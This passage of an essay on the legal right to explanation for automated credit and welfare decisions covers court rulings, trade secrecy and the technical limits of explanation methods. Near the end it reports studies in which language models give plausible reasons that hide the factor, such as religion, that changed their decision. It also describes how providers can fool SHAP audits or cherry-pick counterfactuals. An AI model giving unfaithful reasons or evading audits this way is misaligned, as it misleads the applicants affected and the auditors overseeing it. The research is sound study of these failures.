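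These treaties are explicitly based on human rights, while EU law has more mixed grounds. The GDPR refers to the Charter's right to data protection, but the Consumer Credit Directive is consumer law and the Platform Work Directive is mostly labor law. BEUC calls Article 86 a consumer right, whereas the Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) places it within an approach based on fundamental and human rights, because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A purely consumer-based right would leave out people like Marta, who depend on the state for their income and aren't anyone's customers.

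American credit law shows how much a narrow consumer rule can achieve. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. The rule applies whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision, so no one has to determine whether it was "solely automated". The lender must name the factors that mattered most, such as a short credit history, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

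In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, withdrew its guidance telling lenders that a complex algorithm was no excuse for vague reasons. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and a binding regulation. The duty is modest, since a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against the applicant, and doesn't have to show that the factor is fair.

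Colorado's 2024 AI law would have covered much more than credit. It required companies to give the main reasons for adverse decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and other important matters when a high-risk system had played a substantial part. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it before it took effect with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. Much like Article 86, the new law requires a plain account of an adverse decision and of the automated system's part in it. It also lets people seek correction of wrong data and a human review.

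The UK has kept the distinction between solely automated decisions and those involving people, which causes Marta's problem. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions in many more situations than before, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant decision of this kind must receive information about it and be able to comment, get a human to intervene and contest it. These safeguards do not apply if a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. The Department for Work and Pensions says its staff will decide about the Universal Credit claims its AI model picks out. If they really do, those claimants will have to rely on benefits law or general public law for an explanation.

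India's Supreme Court recognized privacy as a constitutional right in 2017, but the data protection statute that followed gives people no right to an explanation of a decision. They can ask for a summary of their data and have mistakes corrected. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the Right to Information Act covers the state. That older law requires public authorities to give reasons for administrative decisions to the people affected, so a claimant whose benefits stopped could ask why, but a loan applicant rejected by a private lender could not use it.

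## What may be kept secret

CK won the case about her phone contract, but only after years of litigation, partly because the credit agency called its method a trade secret. Anyone these laws cover can face the same claim of secrecy. Such claims often protect real interests, and most defenders of a right to explanation accept that the right has to give way to some of them.

### What a company could lose

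A credit agency may spend years collecting data on who repaid their debts and testing which facts predict it. It usually can't patent the result, and copyright protects the text of its software but not the idea that a borrower should lose 30 points for four recent credit card applications, so secrecy is often the only protection left. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The agency can't take a secret back once a rival has it, and anyone, including a rival's employees, can request a first copy of their own data for free.

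Even individual explanations can reveal how a model works. Suppose an agency scores customers by adding up points, and tells one customer that her five years of credit history earned her 40. If every year counts the same, each is worth 8 points. A rival that collected enough of these explanations could work out the whole scoring table. Complex models are harder to copy this way, but *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) shows that one common type of explanation lets outsiders reconstruct a model with far fewer queries than they would need with its predictions alone. That result assumes outsiders can choose which cases to ask about, which a rival that only collects other people's explanations cannot do.

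This is a good reason to protect exact weights and formulas, but a weak one for hiding which facts count and roughly how much. FICO, whose scores most American lenders use, has stayed in business while telling the public that payment history makes up about 35 percent of a score and amounts owed about 30 percent. Much of an agency's value also lies in its files, and a rival that learned the formula would still lack the data to put into it.

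Marta's benefits agency has no competitors, so it could rely on this argument only on behalf of a contractor that built its model.

### Other people's data

An explanation can also reveal someone else's private information. If the agency told Marta that it had counted a second earner with €2,900 a month at her address, she would learn her brother's salary. If a neighbor had reported her, the details might identify the neighbor. The expert wanted CK to see the list of other customers' scores, which raised the same problem.

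An agency can often solve this problem by removing names or describing groups instead of individuals. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), SCHUFA scores a person by matching them with statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past, and it could describe such a group without identifying anyone in it. Removing a name doesn't help when the other person is Marta's only brother, because she would know who he is. But the agency could leave out his salary and tell her that it thinks he lives with her, which is all she needs to correct the mistake.

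### People who know the rules

The Dutch government kept SyRI's indicators secret because it feared that fraudsters would avoid them. The strongest form of this argument is that disclosure would harm honest people as well as the state. If fraudsters learn to look innocent, the model catches fewer of them, and honest people like Marta make up a larger share of those it flags. Similarly, if credit scores stop predicting defaults, lenders may charge everyone more.

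The risk of gaming depends on the input. A claimant with hidden assets who knew about the bank-balance indicator could have €9,000 paid to a cousin, or in ten installments, so that his balance didn't jump even though he was just as rich. A borrower who learns that overdue bills lower her score can usually improve it only by paying them, which is what the lender wants. Some inputs fall in between. Someone who closes two credit cards the day before applying for a loan has fewer cards, but she may be no more likely to repay. Nobody can change their date of birth, so an agency that hides its use of age can't be doing it to prevent gaming.

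There is some evidence that people game scoring formulas. Colombia used interviews to score poor households and decide who could join social programs. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that scores suddenly began to bunch just below the eligibility threshold around the time local officials received the formula. The bunching was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Keeping the formula from households would not have prevented this, because the officials had it.

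Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) studied the problem in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. In a field experiment in Kenya, they paid people according to how they used their phones. Participants changed their behavior to earn more, and some habits were easier to change than others. The researchers estimated how hard each habit was to change and built a rule that relied less on those that were easy to fake. It worked better than a standard model when people knew the rules.

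Disclosure can also produce the behavior a lender wants. In a field experiment with more than 400,000 American student loan borrowers, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) found that those sent messages about how to see their FICO score made fewer late payments. This was a real change in behavior, though a small one, and the borrowers learned only their scores, not the formula.

An agency has a fair case for hiding exact thresholds and easily faked indicators from the public. That case is harder to make for individual explanations. Once the agency writes to Marta that a deposit triggered her review, she can tell everyone else, and after a few hundred such letters the indicator is no longer secret. But she can't defend herself without the letter. The agency could reduce the damage by checking some claimants at random, since knowing the indicators wouldn't help fraudsters avoid those checks.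 It could also ask about large deposits before it stops anyone's payments.

### Handing the secret to a judge

None of these arguments justifies hiding a controller's method from a regulator or judge who is bound by confidentiality. The EU's Court of Justice based its solution in *Dun & Bradstreet* on this point.

Under Austria's data protection act, people generally had no right of access if granting it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such an exclusion. The right of access has to be weighed against the trade secret in each case, so a national legislature can't settle the result in advance.

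A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It could let CK see everything, or let her know that her address had lowered her score but withhold the formula. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, weighing these interests should not result in the person receiving no information.

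This also partly answers Metikoš's complaint that nobody can check a controller's explanation. A judge with the formula and CK's data could check whether the explanation CK received was true, even if CK never saw the formula. But the judge would probably need an expert, as the Vienna court did, and CK would have to argue for access to material whose contents she could only guess at.

The procedure has gaps. A commentary on Mondaq expects further questions about when and how controllers should involve the authority, and notes the extra work for regulators. Suppose a credit agency receives 10,000 requests a year and considers its weights secret. Sending the regulator 10,000 files would be impractical. But if the agency can refuse and hand over the material only when someone complains, most people will never benefit from the procedure.

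### SCHUFA wins its appeals

In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) complained in September that German civil courts had mostly kept their old positions after the CJEU's rulings and found new arguments for them. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25).

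The reasoning in the four judgments is almost identical, and *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the first in detail. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had passed on about him over the previous twelve months. For each score, it used pluses and minuses to grade several types of data, such as earlier payment problems, recent credit activity and the length of his credit history. The stated probability that he would pay varied between 2.13 and 22.43 percent for inquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not say why.

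A man sued SCHUFA, the German credit agency, for an explanation of how it had calculated his scores. A court in Chemnitz ruled against him, but in October 2025 the appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most. The order did not require SCHUFA to reveal its algorithm. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice set the order aside.

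The Federal Court of Justice held that, under the GDPR, SCHUFA has to explain its calculation only if a score significantly affected the person, which requires that a bank or other business relied on it heavily in deciding about a contract. The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the man. Their court must now examine whether a business relied on his scores in this way. The claimants may also reword two requests that the judges considered too vague, one for the criteria that influence the score "most" and the other for the score's significance.

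### What SCHUFA has to explain

The court's reasoning is much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. SCHUFA had argued that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. The judges rejected this as a general objection because even a real trade secret has no absolute protection, and a court or regulator has to weigh the interests. They held that if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain the criteria it used to grade each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as very different scores for the same bank. It need not supply a complex formula or describe every step, as the CJEU had already said.

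In 2014, a different panel of the same court let SCHUFA keep its formula, weights and comparison groups secret. The new judgments still protect the formula, but SCHUFA can no longer withhold its weights just by calling them a trade secret. Nicolas (2026) points out in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that it remains open how much detail SCHUFA must give. The court in Dresden will have to decide that, and SCHUFA might still persuade it that a particular weight should stay secret.

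The Federal Court of Justice also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. A rejected customer can't see how the bank made its decision, but OLG Nürnberg (2025), a ruling by the appeal court in Nuremberg, left the whole burden of proof on the customer, on the ground that SCHUFA couldn't see this either. Five other appeal courts had taken the same approach, but the Federal Court of Justice departed from it. A customer now only has to show that SCHUFA sent a business a score and that the business made an unfavorable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. That seems fairer, since SCHUFA deals with these businesses regularly and could ask them how they use its scores.

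The judges were doubtful about the "base score", which was 20.22 percent in this man's case. SCHUFA says it calculates this figure only for the person's own information and never sends it to businesses. If the Dresden court finds this to be true, the base score does not affect anyone's contracts and SCHUFA does not have to explain it. A person could then see that his score was very low and have no right under the GDPR to know why.

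Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier burden of proof but criticizes the court for letting people inspect the calculation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Hubrig thinks this turns a right that should give people control over their data into a way to limit damage afterwards. The criticism is fair on grounds of both privacy and planning, since a borrower who learns the criteria before applying could put her affairs in order. But the problem is partly due to the limits that the GDPR itself sets on the right.

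The judges also found no right under the GDPR to learn how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. A rejected borrower can therefore find out that her many changes of address counted against her, but not whether people who move often are more likely to default. A new scoring provision in Germany's data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, may help. An earlier draft of it, which lapsed before parliament passed it, covered the weights of the most influential criteria and the significance of the score (Blasek, 2025).

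SCHUFA has given up some of its secrecy. Blasek reports that its older method used more than 250 criteria to produce scores for six industries. Since the spring of 2026, SCHUFA has been moving to a new score with twelve criteria that it discloses. It is too early to tell whether borrowers will use them to manipulate their scores. But because SCHUFA discloses these criteria voluntarily, it will find it hard to argue that answering customers' questions about their old scores would threaten its business.

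### The BOSCO case

The claimants in Germany wanted to know about their own scores, but in Spain a foundation that had never applied for anything asked for the entire source code of a program called BOSCO. When people apply to an electricity company for a discount on their bills, the company uses BOSCO, which belongs to the government, to check whether they are entitled to it.

Civio, a Madrid foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing some people who met the legal conditions. In 2018, Civio asked for the technical specification, the test results and the source code. Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. Civio went to court for the code and lost twice.

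The government's two main objections were that it held copyright in the code as the program's owner, and that attackers could use the code to find weaknesses in the program. The program is connected to databases of sensitive personal information, since some people qualify for the discount because of a disability or as victims of gender-based violence.

On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to give it access to BOSCO's code. The court treated access to public information as a right with a constitutional basis, one that matters more as the state hands decisions to software. It accepted that copyright can limit this right, but only after a court has weighed the interests. The state had written BOSCO to administer a public benefit, not to sell it. On security, the judges thought publishing the code could encourage the government to build the program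 more carefully and help outsiders find weaknesses the government had missed.

The security argument deserved to be taken seriously, because publishing code with an unrepaired flaw helps attackers in the short run. But a government can repair flaws before it publishes the code, and it can leave out passwords and personal data. Gaming is hardly a concern with BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already public law. The code should only apply those conditions, and the public has even more reason to see it if it does anything else.

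The law doesn't list the indicators that a fraud-detection model uses, and the BOSCO ruling doesn't oblige Marta's agency to publish them. A court might also weigh the interests differently if a private company owned the code.

The BOSCO ruling is compatible with the CJEU's view that an algorithm is not an adequate explanation for the person affected. Few applicants for a discount could read the code, but Civio can find people who can, and one mistake they discover may affect thousands of applicants.

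### Reasons to withhold, and from whom

European courts now allow a company to withhold its formula from a customer as a trade secret, but the company must still give her some explanation. It cannot use trade secrecy to withhold the formula from the judge or regulator who decides what she may see. The explanation may leave out details that would expose other people.

Courts have been more willing to accept the risk of gaming as a reason for secrecy when the state is looking for serious criminals, as in the air travel case. Even there, the judge had to be able to see the criteria, and in the SyRI case the government's refusal to show the judges its model counted against it. An agency that wants to hide an indicator from Marta should therefore expect to have to show it to a court.

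People who haven't received an adverse decision are entitled to the least information from a private company. In Germany, someone who is merely curious about their SCHUFA score can see the score and the data, but has no right under the GDPR to know how the score was calculated. Campaign groups generally can't use transparency laws to get information from a credit agency either. They have a better chance with the state, although BOSCO was an unusually easy case because the rules were public, the government owned the program and Civio had already found mistakes.

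American courts have allowed more secrecy, and neither Northpointe nor SAS ever had to reveal its method. But the Houston judge and the Conseil constitutionnel both thought that a public authority using a secret method should bear the consequences of the secrecy. This is probably the best answer to a company that says disclosure would ruin it. The company can keep its method secret, but a public authority then has to find another basis for taking away someone's job or income.

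## Whether a complex model can be truthfully explained

A lender with nothing to hide may still struggle to explain its decisions if its model is complex enough, though some of the difficulty arises even with a very simple one.

Suppose a lender gives applicants half a point for every €1,000 of annual income and one point for every €1,000 of savings, and subtracts eight points for each missed payment. The pass mark is 24. Lena earns €40,000, has €4,000 in savings and has missed one payment. Her score is 20 + 4 − 8 = 16, so the lender turns her down. The lender doesn't publish its rules, so Lena asks for an explanation.

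### Two true accounts of one refusal

Lena is eight points short. She would have passed with any one of these changes:

- no missed payment
- €8,000 more in savings
- €16,000 more in income

Each is a true counterfactual explanation, and so are many combinations, such as €4,000 more in savings and €8,000 more in income. Let $x_0$ be Lena's data, $f$ the scoring rule and $t$ the pass mark. Lena failed, so $f(x_0) < t$. A counterfactual is any set of data $x_C$ for which $f(x_C) \ge t$.

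Stricter definitions require the nearest such point, the one that changes Lena's data least. But someone has to decide how to measure the change. If the lender counts how many facts change, the three changes above are equally small. If it counts euros, the change in savings is smaller than the change in income, but the lender still has to decide how many euros a missed payment is worth. The EU's Court of Justice left this choice open when it suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough for a credit profile.

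The lender could instead use feature attributions, which compare Lena with someone else, usually the average applicant:

| | Lena | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 (20 points) | €46,000 (23 points) | −3 |
| Savings | €4,000 (4 points) | €9,000 (9 points) | −5 |
| Missed payments | 1 (−8 points) | 0.25 (−2 points) | −6 |
| Score | 16 | 30 | −14 |

Without the missed payment, Lena would gain eight points, not the six that the −6 might suggest, because the −6 compares her with the average applicant, who has a quarter of a missed payment. The attributions also depend on the comparison group, so two different lists can both be correct. Suppose the people the lender accepts earn €50,000 on average, with €13,000 in savings and 0.125 missed payments. Compared with them, Lena's attributions are −5 for income, −9 for savings and −7 for the missed payment, so her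 savings replace the missed payment as her biggest problem.

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, extends this calculation to models in which factors affect each other. It starts with other applicants' data, replaces these with Lena's one fact at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the average score. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages over every possible order. With $d$ factors, the value for factor $j$ is

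$$\Phi_j(x_0)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $v(S)$ is the average score when the factors in $S$ have Lena's values and the rest have other applicants' values. The SHAP values always add up to the difference between her score and the average. This lender's model only adds points, so the order makes no difference and SHAP gives the numbers in the table.

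### A true explanation that fails

Now suppose the lender adds a rule that takes away 12 points from anyone who has recently started a new job. Lena hasn't, so her score is still 16 and all three counterfactuals are still true. The lender tells her that she would have passed with €8,000 more in savings.

Lena finds a job that pays €46,000, saves the €8,000 and applies again. Her score is now 23 + 12 − 8 − 12 = 15, one point lower than before, and the lender refuses her again.

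What the lender told Lena was true of an imaginary applicant exactly like her except for the savings. She took it as advice about her own future, in which other things would change too. Attributions would have given her little warning. If one applicant in ten has a new job, SHAP gives Lena +1.2 for not having one, which is the smallest number on her list even though the rule on new jobs carries the heaviest single penalty.

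### What an explanation rules out

Lena could have received the same letter from a lender without the new-job rule, so the letter didn't help her tell the two lenders apart. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build a general test on this idea. The test starts from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all models that the lender might be using, as far as Lena knows. Once she learns her score, only the models that would give her 16 are left. The explanation then leaves only those of which it is also true. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex, which they measure by Rademacher complexity:

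$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\bigl(s_1\,g(a_1)+\dots+s_n\,g(a_n)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

To measure the complexity of the set of models, we toss a coin for each of $n$ random applicants, $a_1$ to $a_n$, and write $s_i = +1$ for heads and $s_i = -1$ for tails. We then find the model in the set whose scores best match the tosses. If the set contains a good match however the coins fall, its complexity is high, and Lena learns almost nothing about how the lender treats other applicants from knowing that the lender's model is in the set. An explanation that leaves this complexity unchanged is uninformative, even if it rules out a few odd models.

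The results depend on what Lena already knows about the model. Many concern decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions used to sort any one applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model could be |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counterfactual | Any decision tree or any continuous function | Any tree up to a fixed depth |
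| Nearest counterfactual | Neither of these | Any decision tree or any continuous function |
| SHAP values | Any decision tree, or any sum of trees with one for each factor | Any tree up to a fixed depth |

A deep tree can split applicants finely enough to put someone with Lena's income and €12,000 in savings in a tiny box. It can accept anyone inside the box and do anything outside it, so the counterfactual that Lena would have been accepted with €12,000 in savings is true but useless. SHAP values depend on the average score and on the scores of people who share at least one exact value with Lena, such as an income of €40,000. A deep tree can isolate other applicants in boxes so small that nobody inside shares a value with her, and treat them in any way without affecting her SHAP values. The nearest counterfactual is more informative because it guarantees that no smaller change would have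 been enough, which describes the model's decisions in a whole region around Lena. But practical software usually stops at a nearby change that works, without proving that it is the nearest.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are hardly appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act unless the developer adds something, such as an assurance that the model is simple. Their result holds even when the developer acts in good faith and the software calculates perfectly.

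But this is a worst-case result. Real lending models seldom draw tiny boxes around single applicants, and a lender that publicly commits to a simple model makes its explanations informative. The test also gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't measure how much Lena has learned.

More importantly, it measures what an explanation reveals about the model in general, and Lena may not need that. Suppose the missed payment is a mistake in the lender's records. She then learns from the first counterfactual that she would have passed with her true data. That fact about a single point is all she needs to get the decision changed, however strangely the model treats everyone else. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation only has to account for one decision. They reply that explanation methods probe the model on other data, so it is fair to judge them by what they reveal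 about those data. That is a good way to compare methods, but it doesn't make the first counterfactual any less useful to someone with a false record.

### Explanation cards

Planning is harder, because Lena has to know what happens if her circumstances change. Günther and several of the same researchers suggest in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever provides an explanation should also state how far people can rely on it. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. This plan takes up to three things for granted:

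- **Monotonicity.** Having more money than the explanation asks for does no harm. If the bank accepts someone with data $x$, it also accepts $x + \lambda e_j$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$, where $e_j$ stands for one more unit of income or savings.
- **Stability of the counterfactual.** The suggestion still works if other facts change within certain limits, such as her age. There is a box around $x_C$ in which $f(x) \ge t$ everywhere.
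- **Stability around the input.** The same change would also help similar people whom the bank refuses. There is a box around $x_0$ in which $f(x) < t \le f(x + (x_C - x_0))$ everywhere.

The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it meets at least one of the two stability conditions; monotonicity alone is not enough to make it informative.

Even with the simpler set of rules, the suggestion that Lena save €8,000 more meets neither stability condition. It would bring her to exactly 24 points, so the lender would refuse her again if her income fell by €100. If she saved €10,000 more, she would have 26 points, and her income could fall to €36,000 before she failed. With the new-job rule, she could read on a card that this holds only while she stays in her present job, and that in a new job at €46,000 she would need €21,000 in savings.

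The paper's sample card comes from a real decision tree trained on old German credit data. The card tells an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. This will work as long as the applicant keeps that much there and doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a different job or more dependants might. The card adds that similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same refusal and suggestion.

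An applicant who reads this card might well ask why she should be refused a loan for opening a checking account. She would never have thought to ask without the card, but it doesn't contain the answer, because it explains the model without justifying it. A card can also show that the stable region is too small to be useful. The paper doesn't test whether applicants understand the cards, and leaves that to later studies.

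The card for SHAP has to be more technical. In one example, the SHAP values for age are higher among older patients, yet the model would give one patient a lower risk of heart disease if he were older. The model combines age with other factors, such as chest pain during exercise, so changing his age also changes the SHAP values for those factors. A card for doctors therefore shows both the SHAP values and how the prediction changes with age.

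### A provider with something to gain

A lender that also sells savings accounts might tell every rejected applicant to save more. In Lena's case this would be true, but it would leave out the missed payment, which may be an error.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Bob tells Alice that he would have approved her loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He knows that he would also have approved it if she had been a man. Bob has declared that he prefers explanations that change as few facts as possible, so by his own standard he should have told her that instead. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked when it isn't the best by the explainer's own true criterion.

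To test how easily an auditor could catch this, the researchers then simulated a provider who claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor with all the code would have noticed nothing in the first 10 cases, but eight of the first 100 would have given the provider away. Explanation software often searches at random, which makes detection harder if the auditor doesn't know the random settings. The researchers ran the software with 100 different settings, with and without the secret restriction. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted explanations looked better than the unrestricted ones because they had fewer changes on average.

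A provider can also look at all the possible explanations before choosing a respectable criterion for selecting one. Hinns and colleagues therefore have less confidence in detecting manipulation afterwards than in standard, reproducible procedures that leave the provider few choices.

Attributions can be faked in a different way, as researchers demonstrated in 2020. To calculate SHAP values, software tests the model on artificial combinations of data that few real applicants would have. A dishonest lender can add a program that detects these tests and sends them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model decides about real people. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack, and SHAP again presented irrelevant factors as the most important. A newer method for checking explanations always rated the correct one above the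 false ones.

However, the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that a provider can make an unfair model look fair, even to outsiders who see its predictions, if they rely on explanations the provider produces afterwards. An auditor should therefore examine the model itself, which Lena can't do.

### Models simple enough to read

None of this would matter much if Lena could read the model. Her lender's four rules fit in one sentence, and anyone who knew them would see that a new job was a bad idea. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. Metikoš's proposed reform would require this. The main objection is that readable models make more mistakes.

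Researchers usually compare lending models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Good evidence once supported the objection. In a 2015 comparison of 41 credit-scoring methods, those that combine many models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

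More recent tests include a readable method called the explainable boosting machine. It learns a curve for each factor, and sometimes for a few pairs of factors, then adds up the results, so anyone can see from the income curve how much a given income contributes to the total. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), its average AUC across 40 datasets was 0.9188, slightly above the 0.9174 and 0.9168 of two leading complex methods. It did especially well on the 16 datasets that were synthetic. The paper's own methods, which produce more compact models, were 0.6 to 1.4 points behind.

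Health data gave a similar result. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that an explainable boosting machine, which is a readable model, reached an AUC of 0.8430, while its main complex rivals reached between 0.8430 and 0.8440. It also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, whereas one rival took about 19 minutes. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 methods for building readable models on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep a model's structure as small as possible took much longer to train.

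Lenders can also keep a complex model and restrict it. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, constrained models so that some factors could move a score only in the expected direction. A higher debt burden, for example, could never improve it. This usually reduced AUC by less than 0.2 percent on large datasets and by up to about 3 percent on small ones. The restricted model is still too complicated to read, but the lender could truthfully promise Lena that more savings will never lower her score. That promise wouldn't have saved her second application, because the new-job rule doesn't break it.

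So for data that fit into a table, such as income and missed payments, a lender can usually have a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy. But a readable model can still have dozens of curves, which an adviser could use more easily than Lena could. A small loss of AUC can also affect many people if a lender handles a million applications, and none of these tests used a welfare-fraud model like the one that flagged Marta.

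A lender can also misrepresent a readable model. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that the equation readers see may be a pruned version of the model whose accuracy is reported. If Lena's lender published its rules but left out the one about new jobs to keep the list short, she would make the same mistake again.

### Language models that give reasons in words

A lender could give Lena's whole application, including a letter about her circumstances that would not fit into a table, to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. She would receive a fluent paragraph that was much easier to understand than a list of SHAP values. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it matches what led to the decision.

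There are general reasons to doubt that a complex model can be truthfully explained. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision, so the lender might be explaining a decision it would not otherwise have made.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that affect decisions but don't appear in the stated reasons. They gave seven language models applications for loans, jobs and university places, changed one detail at a time, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's reasoning used that detail as a reason. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one,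 citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the ground that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time.

Most of the hidden effects in hiring favored women or applicants with names associated with Black people, by about three to five points. The effects were small, and in many other cases the models' explanations did include the factor that had made a difference. But a rejected applicant has no way to know whether her explanation omits such a factor, since its account of her debts would be sensible and its figures correct.

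Language models have also been poor at giving counterfactuals for their own decisions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease, and then to state what change would have produced a different answer. The changes usually worked but were far larger than necessary. To get a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest possible house with the most bedrooms and bathrooms. This is like telling Lena that she would have got the loan with €500,000 in savings. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, the share that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent. This is like telling Lena that another €2,000 would have been enough when it would not have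 been.

Other studies compared models' stated reasons with SHAP values. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used loan and bankruptcy data and found that the two often conflicted on whether a factor had counted for or against someone, even among the three most important factors. SHAP isn't entirely reliable, for the reasons Günther and colleagues give, so the conflict doesn't prove that the stated reasons were wrong.

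The most favorable evidence comes from a test that needs no such judge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected decisions and explanations from 18 models, and had other models guess how each would decide when one or two facts were different. They measured how many wrong guesses the explanation prevented:

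$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the guesses were right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide.

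But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five guessing models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Misleading explanations were not usually about sensitive characteristics, however. In predictions of income, they were more common when someone's education or occupation changed, but no more common when sex or race did.

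In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open models answered quiz questions by choosing among several candidate answers, and often cited a fact missing from one candidate's description as the reason for ruling it out. Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again, much as a rejected applicant might. For three models choosing among four options, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the first three when they had six options. Oddly, the strongest result was that, with six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the candidate the model had ruled out than when added to one it hadn't mentioned.

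Companies have released stronger models since these tests, but neither study by Mayne's groups found that more capable commercial models were consistently better at explaining their own decisions. For now, a lender that uses a language model shouldn't treat the model's stated reasons as an explanation of the decision. The lender can instead change one fact in the application at a time and run it again, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. This takes more work, but it tests what the model does.

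### Whether "it cannot be explained" is an excuse

Even if a lender's model really is impossible to explain, Lena may still have a right to an explanation, because the lender chose the model. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but the lender may have had a duty to choose a model it could explain. Similarly, a company that has thrown away its accounts can't show them to the tax office, but it has still broken its duty to keep them.

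Courts and legislators have mostly taken this view. The EU's Court of Justice doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, and French authorities may not rely solely on an algorithm that they can't explain. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) interpret the American duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit as ruling out any model whose main factors the lender can't identify. They consider this rule clear and workable because it covers only a narrow activity. They fear that vaguer duties to explain will be treated as a formality.

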